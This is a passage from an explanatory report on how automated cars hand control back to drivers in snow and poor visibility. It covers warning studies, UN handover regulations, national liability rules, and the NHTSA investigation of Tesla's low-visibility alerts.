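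Vibration can provide information without requiring a glance. Pandey's experiment used an armband with two vibrating elements. Students played a phone game in front of a screen showing a driverless car's simulated journey. Half of them wore the armband, which used five patterns to announce events such as a traffic jam or a closed road 25 seconds ahead. Among the 134 students whose data were analysed, those with the armband identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for the others, and did equally well at the game.

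However, the students with the armband looked up at the road only 36 times on average during 16 minutes of driving, compared with 134 times for the others. Pandey presents this as a success, because the vibrations kept them informed without interrupting the game. In an eyes-off car it could be dangerous, because a driver who waits for a vibration may not notice snow that the car has missed, which someone looking up eight times a minute would have a fair chance of noticing. The students had also spent 15 minutes learning the patterns and practising them just before the drive, and they did worse on the event whose pattern was easily confused with another. They never had to take over, and none of the patterns stood for snow.

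All these displays depend on the runtime monitor. If the monitor misses a limit, the display may still show seven bars, and a driver who has learned to rely on them would be worse off than a driver with no display.

### Requests to watch the road

During eyes-off driving, a monitoring request is an early notice that asks the driver to watch the road temporarily while the system keeps driving. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu et al., 2019) tested the idea with 41 drivers in a simulator. The car approached pedestrian crossings and asked the driver to take over only if pedestrians were crossing. In one condition, it gave a monitoring request 12 seconds before the crossing and, if needed, a takeover request seven seconds later. In the other, it gave only the takeover request, five seconds before the crossing.

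Drivers who had received the monitoring request looked at the road, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a larger safety margin to the pedestrians. They also had 12 seconds' notice in total instead of five, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra time. A comparison with a takeover request given 12 seconds ahead would show whether the monitoring request itself helps. But a car often cannot make a firm request that early, because it is not yet clear whether the driver will be needed. The monitoring request prepares the driver during this uncertain period.

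Snow fits this arrangement fairly well. A road operator's report of snow 4 km ahead is too uncertain to justify a takeover request, but at 130 km/h it gives the driver almost two minutes to put down a phone and look at the road. A warning about a crossing is easier to understand, though, because the driver can see the crossing and check for pedestrians. A warning about snow has to include what is coming and roughly when.

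The car can also ask for attention too early. If it asks two minutes ahead, the driver may look up, see nothing and return to the film before the snow arrives. A sensible design could mention the snow at two minutes but wait until the last 20 or 30 seconds to ask the driver to watch the road. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Heiden that supports the shorter interval. Sounds 20 seconds before a takeover request led drivers to stop their other tasks earlier and look at the road more.

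### Trust, false alarms and how often to warn

A driver's trust is calibrated when they rely on the system as much as its actual performance justifies. A driver who trusts it too much keeps watching a film as snow builds up on the windscreen. One who trusts it too little takes over as soon as snow starts to fall, which is safe if they handle the car well but makes the automation less useful. The right level of trust changes with the conditions, because a system that is excellent on a dry motorway may be poor in a snowstorm.

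*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) examined how quickly trust adjusts. In each of three sessions, 42 students first watched ten videos in which an automated car either handled every situation or failed in every one. They then watched 20 more in which it failed once, four times or six times. Before seeing the outcome, they decided whether they would take over.

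The students' reported trust quickly adjusted to the number of failures, whichever videos they had seen first. Their decisions changed less readily, and those who had started with ten failures were less likely to change their minds after seeing what the car did. If the same is true on the road, an owner who drives all summer without a problem may accept that the system is weaker in snow and still not act on it. But watching videos involves no danger and no real takeover. Ayoub and colleagues also added bad weather to some of the successful drives so that students could not use the weather to predict failures, whereas drivers on the road should treat snow as a sign that the system may fail.

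False alarms tend to reduce what researchers call compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds. Missed dangers tend to reduce reliance, which is staying relaxed when no alarm sounds. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary driving, so drivers could learn to ignore the signal they need in snow. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) raises this concern about monitoring requests, because many of them lead to no takeover.

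People disagree about how often a car should warn its driver. Supporters of frequent early notices can cite the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which drivers performed better after a monitoring request. They can also argue that responding to a notice takes little effort, since the driver only has to look up. If the snow turns out to be light, the driver has been interrupted for a few seconds and has learned something about the system's limits.

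Supporters of few, firm requests argue that these small drawbacks add up. Suppose a car gives 30 early notices in a winter and six of them lead to a takeover request. The driver learns that four out of five notices require no takeover. If the early notice and the takeover request also sound similar, the driver may start to ignore both. If the car gave only the six firm requests, every alarm would require action, but each would come as a surprise.

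The experiments support early notices over a single session, but they hardly test what happens over a whole winter. Pakdamanian and colleagues made a quarter of their takeover requests false, but did not report separately how drivers responded as the false requests accumulated. Jansen, Colley and colleagues studied displays of uncertainty over an unusually long three days, but their 50 participants watched videos and had no car to take over. The evidence therefore favours early notices for now, as long as they differ clearly from takeover requests.

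Drivers may also judge a notice by whether it was true, even if no takeover followed. A light snow shower is enough to confirm "snow in 4 km", but an unexplained "please pay attention" looks like a mistake if nothing follows. If drivers do judge notices this way, stating the cause would help keep them complying as well as teach them the car's limits, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

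### Not knowing who is driving

Mode confusion occurs when a driver misunderstands which driving system is active or what it is doing. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits, where pilots could believe the autopilot was holding an altitude when it had switched to another mode. Van der Ploeg and colleagues attribute it to misreading what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, or not realising what its behaviour means for safety. In snow, a driver might mistake a flashing light for a dirty-sensor message, believe the system can handle ice, or assume it will always give a long warning.

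The risk of confusion grows when one car has several systems. In the BMW 740d that TNO tested, a supervised mode lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, while Personal Pilot lets them look away. Personal Pilot requires a dry road and weather that is not too cold, and TNO's list of conditions for the supervised mode includes neither requirement. On a cold, wet day, the car could therefore offer the hands-off mode but not the eyes-off one. A driver who confused the two might watch a film when they should be watching the road.

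TNO's researchers drove the car on public motorways to find such problems. On one drive, Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car requested a takeover without an advance warning. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor but touched the steering wheel only lightly. The car did not respond to the pedal because it had not detected a firm grip. The driver briefly believed he had taken over when he had not, and he wondered aloud why the car would not accelerate.

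The United Nations rules require the driver to hold the wheel as well as press the pedal, so that a foot resting on the accelerator cannot switch the system off. TNO suggests that the car could respond to the pedal with a spoken reminder to grip the wheel. In snow, a surprised driver is likely to press the brake first, which could cause the same confusion. Gloves might make it more likely, since BMW's manual requires drivers to take them off before using Personal Pilot.

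On another drive, the car approached roadworks and displayed the message "Personal Pilot ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took it as a preliminary reminder. The takeover request came later, with flashing lights and a sound, and he responded promptly because he happened to be watching the road. Someone looking at a phone could have missed the message or assumed that "soon" meant half a minute. An early notice is much less useful if it doesn't tell the driver how much time is left.

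These drives show that mode confusion can happen even to people who have studied the manual, but not how often it happens to owners. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested one car model and looked closely at two of its mode changes. Earlier road studies of Tesla's supervised system also recorded many cases. In one, by Wilson and colleagues, drivers thought the car was steering when it was controlling only the speed, or when they were driving manually. They often noticed the mistake because the car behaved unexpectedly or a researcher told them, rather than by looking at the display.

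### Checking that the driver can respond

Even a clear warning cannot work if the driver is asleep or has left the seat, so driver monitoring systems check for this with a camera and other sensors. BMW allows Personal Pilot to operate only if the driver is sitting upright, is wearing a seat belt and, according to the monitoring systems, can take over. In a supervised car, the camera mainly checks whether the driver is watching the road, while monitoring in an eyes-off car has to establish whether the driver would notice a takeover request and respond in time.

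A small share of sleeping drivers could cause most failed handovers. Suppose 3.38% of drivers are asleep when the request comes, the rate in the study that Hua and colleagues cite. Suppose also, using failure rates invented for this example, that 1% of awake drivers and 80% of sleeping ones fail to take over in the time allowed. About 3.7% of handovers would then fail, and sleeping drivers would cause nearly three-quarters of those failures. If monitoring detected nine out of ten sleeping drivers early enough to wake them fully, the failure rate would fall to about 1.3%. The example shows why detecting sleeping drivers may help more than making the alarm louder for everyone.

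The car can also use the driver's gaze and posture to choose when and how to warn. If the driver is holding a phone, it can warn earlier and send the message to the phone. If the driver is already watching the road, a short tone may be enough. Pakdamanian and colleagues told participants which activity to perform, but drivers on the road may switch from a book to a phone within seconds, and the car would have to detect the change. The car can also check whether the driver has responded to a warning. In their experiment, more than 95% of drivers looked at the road shortly after the takeover request, and the car could have escalated the warning for the rest.

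A camera aimed at the driver can't measure what the driver understands. A driver may look straight ahead while thinking about a film, and someone who wrongly believes the car is still steering may look alert. Sunglasses can also hide the eyes from some cameras, and drivers often need them when low sun reflects off snow.

The check is most useful well before the takeover request. If the camera shows that the driver is asleep when the car receives a report of snow 4 km ahead, the car has almost two minutes to wake the driver. If that fails, the car can slow down or stop while the road is still dry and its sensors still work.

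## The rules for handover, the cars approved under them and who is responsible

UN Regulation No. 157 sets many of the rules for when an eyes-off car sold in Europe must warn its driver and how long it must wait for a response. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

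### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Under the United Nations text, the car must leave room for a full stop before a planned event such as a motorway exit. It must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects an event that was unknown in advance, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings.

At 130 km/h, a full stop after a ten-second wait takes about 520 m, so the car must request a handover at least that far before an exit. For a bank of snow, it may make the request at 150 m if that is where its sensors first detect the snow. A general clause requires every request to leave enough time for a safe transition, but it doesn't specify how much.

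Reports from outside the car make it harder to tell planned events from unplanned ones. If a road operator reports snow 4 km ahead, the snow is arguably known in advance, and the definition of a planned event is not limited to what the system knew when the driver switched it on. A manufacturer that treated reported snow as a planned event would have to leave enough room for the car to stop completely before reaching it. The regulation doesn't clearly require this reading, and a manufacturer could argue that a moving snow shower may never reach the car's route.

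#### Speed and detection range

The regulation ties speed to how far ahead the system can reliably detect objects. The manufacturer declares a top speed for ideal conditions, and the system lowers it during the drive if the weather or the state of its sensors makes that necessary. The minimum detection range is 46 m for a declared top speed of 60 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s². Above 60 km/h, they leave roughly half a second before the brakes act.

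A car can't brake as hard on snow as on a dry road, so the system must lower its speed until it can stop behind a stationary vehicle with the detection range and grip it actually has. A detection range of 60 m is enough for 80 km/h on a dry road, but for only about 58 km/h if snow limits braking to 2.5 m/s².

The system must also continuously check for faults and check its detection range. One example in the regulation is to confirm, after the car starts, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range. But one detection on a clear road is poor evidence of the range in a snow shower an hour later.

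A separate clause requires the manufacturer to have strategies for detecting weather conditions that shorten the range and compensating for them, for example by preventing the system from being switched on, handing control back or slowing down. The regulation sets no limit for snowfall, so the manufacturer chooses one and describes its strategy, which the approval authority's technical service then assesses. The quality of an approval therefore depends on the manufacturer's measurements and the assessor's ability to question them.

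#### The ten seconds

The system may switch on only if the weather and the road allow it to operate. If that changes during the drive, it must request a takeover immediately, and the following sequence begins.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and stop any film on its own screens |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still |
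| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Start the minimum-risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |

The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself, and the manufacturer may choose a longer wait. People often describe the ten seconds as the time a driver has to take over, but a driver who takes the wheel in the twelfth second, with the car already braking, can still end the manoeuvre and drive on.

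The rule requires the system to keep driving for the whole ten seconds. It may slow down but is not normally allowed to stop.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, the car may skip the wait and stop immediately. Snow alone doesn't qualify, because nothing has broken. A single failed sensor doesn't normally qualify either, but it does if something else also affects safe operation. For example, a radar failure might justify an immediate stop in heavy snow but would not in sunshine.

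During the minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car must head for the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. If it can't detect the lane markings, it must choose a path based on the surrounding traffic and the road layout. If snow covers the markings and the driver doesn't respond to the resulting takeover request, the car may therefore have to steer to a standstill without them. Afterwards, it must not set off again by itself, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the car has been restarted.

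#### Checking and releasing the driver

The system must keep checking whether the driver could respond. It must have detected at least two signs that they could, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. In the slowest case, the warning comes 30 seconds after the driver falls asleep, the request 15 seconds later, and the car starts to stop ten seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds. The rule works well when a driver dozes off on a clear road, but not when the driver dozes off shortly before a squall.

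An alert driver can end automated driving by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Once the car has issued a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough if the system confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. The car may not then switch automatically to a supervised mode, so the driver takes on the whole driving task at once. However, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking and stability control stay on. The system must also operate the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can see out. This is useful in snow, because the lidar and radar may have been working well even though the driver couldn't see through the windscreen.

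### The rules adopted in June 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on motorway-like roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted broader rules for automated driving in two parallel texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the regulation takes effect in a country only after that country adopts it through its own procedures.

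The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals but is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate, with the new rules taking effect in about a month.

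#### What a system with a fallback user must do

The new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from features that don't, called ADSF-2. Eyes-off systems are ADSF-1. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, such a system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a safe, controlled state.

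The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its weather and lighting, and present a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, found no numerical performance limits. According to Shoosmiths, a British law firm, the general standard is that the system be as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

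One advantage of a safety case over a fixed number of seconds in snow is that the manufacturer can argue for a time budget that fits the driver and the road, since drivers need different amounts of time. But a safety case is harder to check than a ten-second rule, which an assessor can test with a stopwatch, because the assessor must decide whether the manufacturer's tests covered enough drivers and enough kinds of snow.

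In the new text, a user who is ready to drive is "suitably engaged", which requires touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, road safety experts and several governments proposed guidance in spring 2026 that divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Looking at one zone could be enough in some situations, but a driver who glanced only at the instruments would learn little about a snow-covered road.

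#### What the new rules leave open

In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council requested a series of changes to tighten the handover rules (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). They object that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They want it to state that an early notice does not start the handover, so that a car could warn of snow 4 km ahead without setting off the formal procedure.

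They also propose that the car stop any film it is playing when a handover starts, and strengthen the warning if the user doesn't respond. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires both, so the newer rules are less specific than that regulation on the points that handover experiments have studied most. Another proposal would replace the requirement that the user touch the steering wheel with a requirement that the user be physically able to operate the controls. It would also require the user to have responded appropriately.

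The most important proposal for sudden snow would require a car with too little time for a handover to bring itself to a safe stop instead of asking an unprepared person to drive. That is sensible if the car can still perceive enough of the road to stop, but neither option is good if the squall has already blinded it.

The same group wants the system to give up control gradually as the driver takes over, and to increase its control again if the car begins to behave unsafely. This might have helped the drivers in Gold's experiment, who braked and swerved much harder than people who had been driving all along. In snow, however, it carries a risk because the system would be correcting the driver in the same conditions that led it to hand over control.

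These are proposals, and a UN working group has until January 2029 to deliver amendments. A guidance document on how to apply the rules is also unfinished and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It will not add obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE International proposed wording under which both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules if the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission proposed letting assessors test a system at the edge of its ODD or outside it, so an assessor could, for example, drive into real snow to check whether the takeover request comes in time.

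### Drive Pilot, Personal Pilot and the retreat from eyes-off driving

Mercedes-Benz and BMW dealt with snow mainly by keeping their systems switched off in it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot generally needed dry weather that was not too cold. BMW offered Personal Pilot for driving at night. If rain or snow began during a drive, the system had to ask the driver to take over. Drive Pilot also did this in heavy fog.

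Because of this caution, few drivers can have received a request to take over in the middle of a snowstorm, and these cars have produced little evidence about handovers in snow.

The caution also made the systems hard to sell. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a package of lidar, radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data, according to S&P Global. The system worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h in Germany, but the restrictions on weather and location remained.

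In March 2026, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was still too low to make eyes-off systems profitable, but that BMW would return to them if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025, before BMW and Mercedes-Benz began to pull back, because it was expensive, hard to validate and of limited interest to customers.

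Both German companies now emphasise supervised systems. BMW's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorways, and it changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. Mercedes-Benz developed its system with the chip company Nvidia for motorways and cities. These systems need less hardware and work in more places, and the manufacturer avoids the liability that comes with letting the driver look away.

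Other companies, including Honda, are still planning eyes-off cars. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford is aiming for the same year. In China, the industry ministry approved two models for limited use in December 2025. Changan's was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. According to S&P Global, China still prohibits hands-free driving in both supervised and eyes-off cars. Drivers would therefore take less time to reach the wheel, but eyes-off cars would lose much of their appeal.

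S&P Global expects cheaper sensors, faster computers and better AI development tools to make the next generation more viable, but it forecasts much faster growth for supervised systems until 2030. If that is right, most drivers who meet snow in a partly automated car in the next few years will have no ten-second transition, because they will be using supervised systems, which, in the words of the United Nations rules, "support – but do not replace" the driver.

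### Who is responsible before, during and after the request

Approval under the UN rules lets a manufacturer sell a system, but each country decides whether drivers may use it and who is responsible for a crash. According to S&P Global, Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic are among the few countries that have incorporated UN Regulation No. 157 into national law.

S&P Global also writes that the manufacturer is liable in an eyes-off car. That describes the commercial risk fairly well but simplifies the law, which separates compensation for the victims, punishment for a traffic offence and a claim that the car was defective. A different party can be responsible for each after the same crash.

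Germany's Road Traffic Act treats the person who switches on an eyes-off system as the driver even while the system is driving. The driver may look away from the road but must stay ready to respond. They must take over "without delay" when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. A driver who looks up and sees a snowstorm therefore can't wait for a takeover request. Victims can claim from the vehicle's registered keeper without proving anyone's fault. In practice the keeper's insurer pays, and it may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault.

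The transport directorate DGITM (2022) names a decree of 29 June 2021 as the French rule for vehicles with delegated driving. Under the French highway code, the driver is not criminally responsible for the car's manoeuvres while the system is driving in its permitted conditions. The manufacturer can be criminally responsible if its fault led to a death or an injury. The driver becomes responsible again on taking over, or when the transition period ends if they have not taken over by then.

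French law also requires the system to alert the driver and request a takeover when it anticipates that its permitted conditions will probably cease to apply, not only once they have. This suits snow better than the UN rule for unplanned events, because a car that receives a reliable report of snow ahead can anticipate the problem before its sensors detect it.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The immunity continues after a takeover request until the user takes control or the transition period ends. A company, usually the manufacturer, is legally responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so these protections do not yet apply. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of an automated car pays the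 victims first and can then claim from whoever was at fault.

According to Sidley, the United States has no federal regulation for automated driving, and the rules differ by state. Florida generally treats the automated system as the operator while it is engaged. In other states, courts may have to apply ordinary negligence and product liability law when a driver was watching a film with the manufacturer's permission. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace much of the state-by-state system with a federal framework. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the Global Technical Regulation into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on how cars communicate with their users, and is taking comments until July 2027.

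The table compares the driver's own legal position in an eyes-off car.

| Country | Before the request | Between request and takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | May look away, but must take over if the need is obvious | Must take over without delay | Responsible as an ordinary driver |
| France | Not criminally responsible for the system's manoeuvres | Still protected until the transition period ends | Responsible as an ordinary driver |
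| Great Britain (from 2027) | Immune from prosecution for how the car drives | Still immune until the transition period ends | Responsible as an ordinary driver |
| United States | Depends on the state | Depends on the state, with no national transition period | Generally responsible as an ordinary driver |

### A crash four seconds after the request

Suppose an eyes-off car is travelling at 95 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film, as the system allows. The car enters a snow shower and requests a takeover. Four seconds later, before the driver has touched the wheel, it hits a stationary lorry.

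The system was still driving when the car crashed. UN Regulation No. 157 required it to keep driving for at least another six seconds and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Investigators would therefore start with the car's speed. At 95 km/h, the regulation requires a detection range of about 83 m for a dry road. If the snow allowed braking at only 2.5 m/s², the car needed about 152 m to stop, including the distance covered in the half second before the brakes acted. With a detection range of 83 m, it should have slowed to about 69 km/h. If it was still travelling at 95 km/h, the manufacturer would have a serious problem whatever the driver did.

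It would be hard to blame this driver for being slow. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, people who had been reading and were under no time pressure took a median of 6.06 seconds to take over. The regulation allows the car to wait until the fourth second to strengthen its warning, so the crash came just as the stronger alarm was due. A German court would have to decide whether four seconds without a response is a "delay", and the driver would have a good argument that it isn't. In France, and in Great Britain once the new act takes effect, the driver would still be within the transition period. The driver would probably face no penalty for the way the car drove, and attention would turn to the manufacturer.

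The lorry driver need not wait for this dispute to be settled before being compensated. In Germany, the claim goes to the keeper's insurer, and in Great Britain it goes to the automated car's insurer. French law also requires the insurer to pay. In much of the United States, however, the lorry driver might have to sue the car's driver, the manufacturer or both, and show that someone was negligent or that the car was defective.

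Now suppose that the driver grabs the wheel after two seconds, swerves, skids and hits the same lorry at the fourth second. Automated driving ended before the crash, so in all four countries the driver was formally driving. A driver who took over promptly is therefore in a worse legal position than one who did nothing. The driver can still argue that the manufacturer is responsible because the car was going too fast or issued its takeover request too late, and no ordinary person could have handled the situation. Courts have had little opportunity to decide when that argument should succeed.

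Telling these two versions apart depends on the car's records. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder that logs the takeover request, how the driver ended automated driving, and any detected collision. Each timestamp need only be accurate to within one second, so a recorded interval of four seconds could have lasted anywhere from two to six. The recorder must preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so it should show that the driver took over before the crash, but it may not show whether the driver had one second to steer or three.

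It also records the request only as the result of an "unplanned event", a category that covers roadworks as well as snow. Investigators would need other evidence of the weather, such as camera images or reports from a nearby weather station. The Global Technical Regulation may help. A May 2026 amendment to its draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets the recording interval for images at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the event is the crash, the images would begin three seconds before the request and could show how thick the snow already was.

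Those three seconds of images could count against a German driver. If they show dense snow and a cabin camera shows that the driver had looked up at it, the duty to take over may have begun before the car issued a takeover request. The same images would support the driver's case if the snow appeared only in the last second.

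## Tesla's low-visibility warnings and the US investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, includes software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. It is the best-documented system on public roads for warning drivers about a perception limit, because the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating it since October 2024. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the software may have failed to warn drivers in time, but it has not established a defect.

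FSD is a supervised system, so its drivers have to watch the road at all times. The crashes involved glare, fog and airborne dust, not snow. They are mainly evidence about whether a camera-based monitor can detect when its cameras no longer work well enough. This also matters in snow, because falling flakes reduce contrast much as fog and dust do. But glare, fog and dust don't freeze onto a lens or make the road slippery, so the crashes provide no evidence about those effects.

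Eyes-off cars such as BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's have had lidar and radar as well as cameras, so their monitors have more evidence. However, a missed alert would be more dangerous in these cars, because the driver may be watching a film.

### A car with only cameras

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection" system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation.

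Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for dropping radar. He said that the cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information, and that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. The first reason has some merit, because software with two sensors has to choose which one to use, and in the test collision with a police car described earlier, it chose the wrong one.

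Jalopnik objects that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar, so radar helps most when cameras fail. Removing radar also makes monitoring harder, because the monitor can no longer compare the cameras with the radar and has to rely largely on the camera images alone.

Tesla has published little about how its monitor works. NHTSA asked about the training data and thresholds for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that each is a trained classifier that scores how degraded the view is and reacts when the score passes a set value.

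### The nine crashes

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, almost seven months later, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not say the crash prompted the update.

NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, it was responding to four crashes. A 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one, and the other three involved Model 3 cars. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

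On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more thorough stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. By then, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and was about to examine six more recent incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the driver got no alert or got one too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

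Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not mean that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected cases that had ended in a crash. If the monitor warned the driver in time in 9,500 of 10,000 drives into severe glare, it would miss 500. If the driver noticed the danger anyway in 491 of those, the remaining nine would end in a crash. An investigator who looked only at the crashes would find that the monitor had failed every time, although it had worked in 95% of the drives.

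The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced a separate audit of Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

### What NHTSA wants Tesla to measure

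NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. Together they show what a regulator thinks a manufacturer should know about a low-visibility warning system. One request divides the handover into intervals, which Tesla must report for each condition and level of severity.

| Interval | Problem that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| From when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it | The monitor reacts too slowly |
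| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | The software waits too long to act |
| From first detection until the alert | The car has detected the problem but is slow to tell the driver |
| From the alert until the system disengages | The driver has too little time to take over |

A car travelling at 100 km/h reaches a fog bank 200 m ahead in 7.2 seconds. If the system takes three seconds to recognise the fog and another second to alert the driver, 3.2 seconds remain. In the motorway trial of Autopilot, Tesla's older supervised system, the median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, so nearly half of those drivers would have entered the fog before taking over. If the system disengaged two seconds after the alert, the car would typically travel about 30 m with neither the system nor the driver in control. The drivers in the trial were in no hurry, and people facing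 an obvious danger would probably respond faster.

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list only those conditions it has already discovered.

The letter also requires Tesla to state the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA could use these distances to calculate the highest speed at which the car could still stop for an object ahead. This request doesn't mention snow, but the letter's definition of reduced visibility includes anything in the air that obscures the view and that the car cannot clear, which seems to cover falling snow.

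#### False alarms and misses

NHTSA also wants the monitor's confusion matrix, which counts correct alarms, false alarms, misses, and cases in which the monitor correctly gave no alarm. From these counts, NHTSA could calculate the share of poor-visibility cases that the monitor missed, which it can't do from the crash reports. Tesla must also state how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training and test data contain. A monitor could score well overall and still be poor at detecting dust if the test data contained hardly any examples of it.

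NHTSA also asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, including whether those changes caused more missed detections. Tesla had good reason to want fewer false detections. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed Tesla users who described "phantom braking", or hard braking for no visible reason. The users associated it with the change from radar to cameras, and some stopped using the system for a while. A less sensitive monitor would probably annoy fewer drivers, but it would also fail to detect fog more often.

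#### From red to yellow

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. Removing the chime is a concern because, in experiments on warning signals, drivers respond more slowly to light alone than to light with sound. A driver who is watching the road, as FSD requires, may not notice a silent message on a screen.

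A quieter alert is defensible. If "degraded" means only that the system is working less well, Tesla could save the red warning and chime for when the driver must take over at once, and drivers would be less likely to get used to them. But this works only if the louder alarm comes in time. The change cannot explain the fatal crash, which happened the year before.

For each crash, NHTSA wants the number of visibility alerts during the drive and the time between the last alert and the collision. Tesla has to sort the alerts into those that were only visual, those that also had sound, and those the driver never received. The last group could be the most revealing, because it might include cases where the monitor detected poor visibility but the car didn't tell the driver. Tesla could fix that failure without improving the monitor.

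### Tesla's position and its public claims

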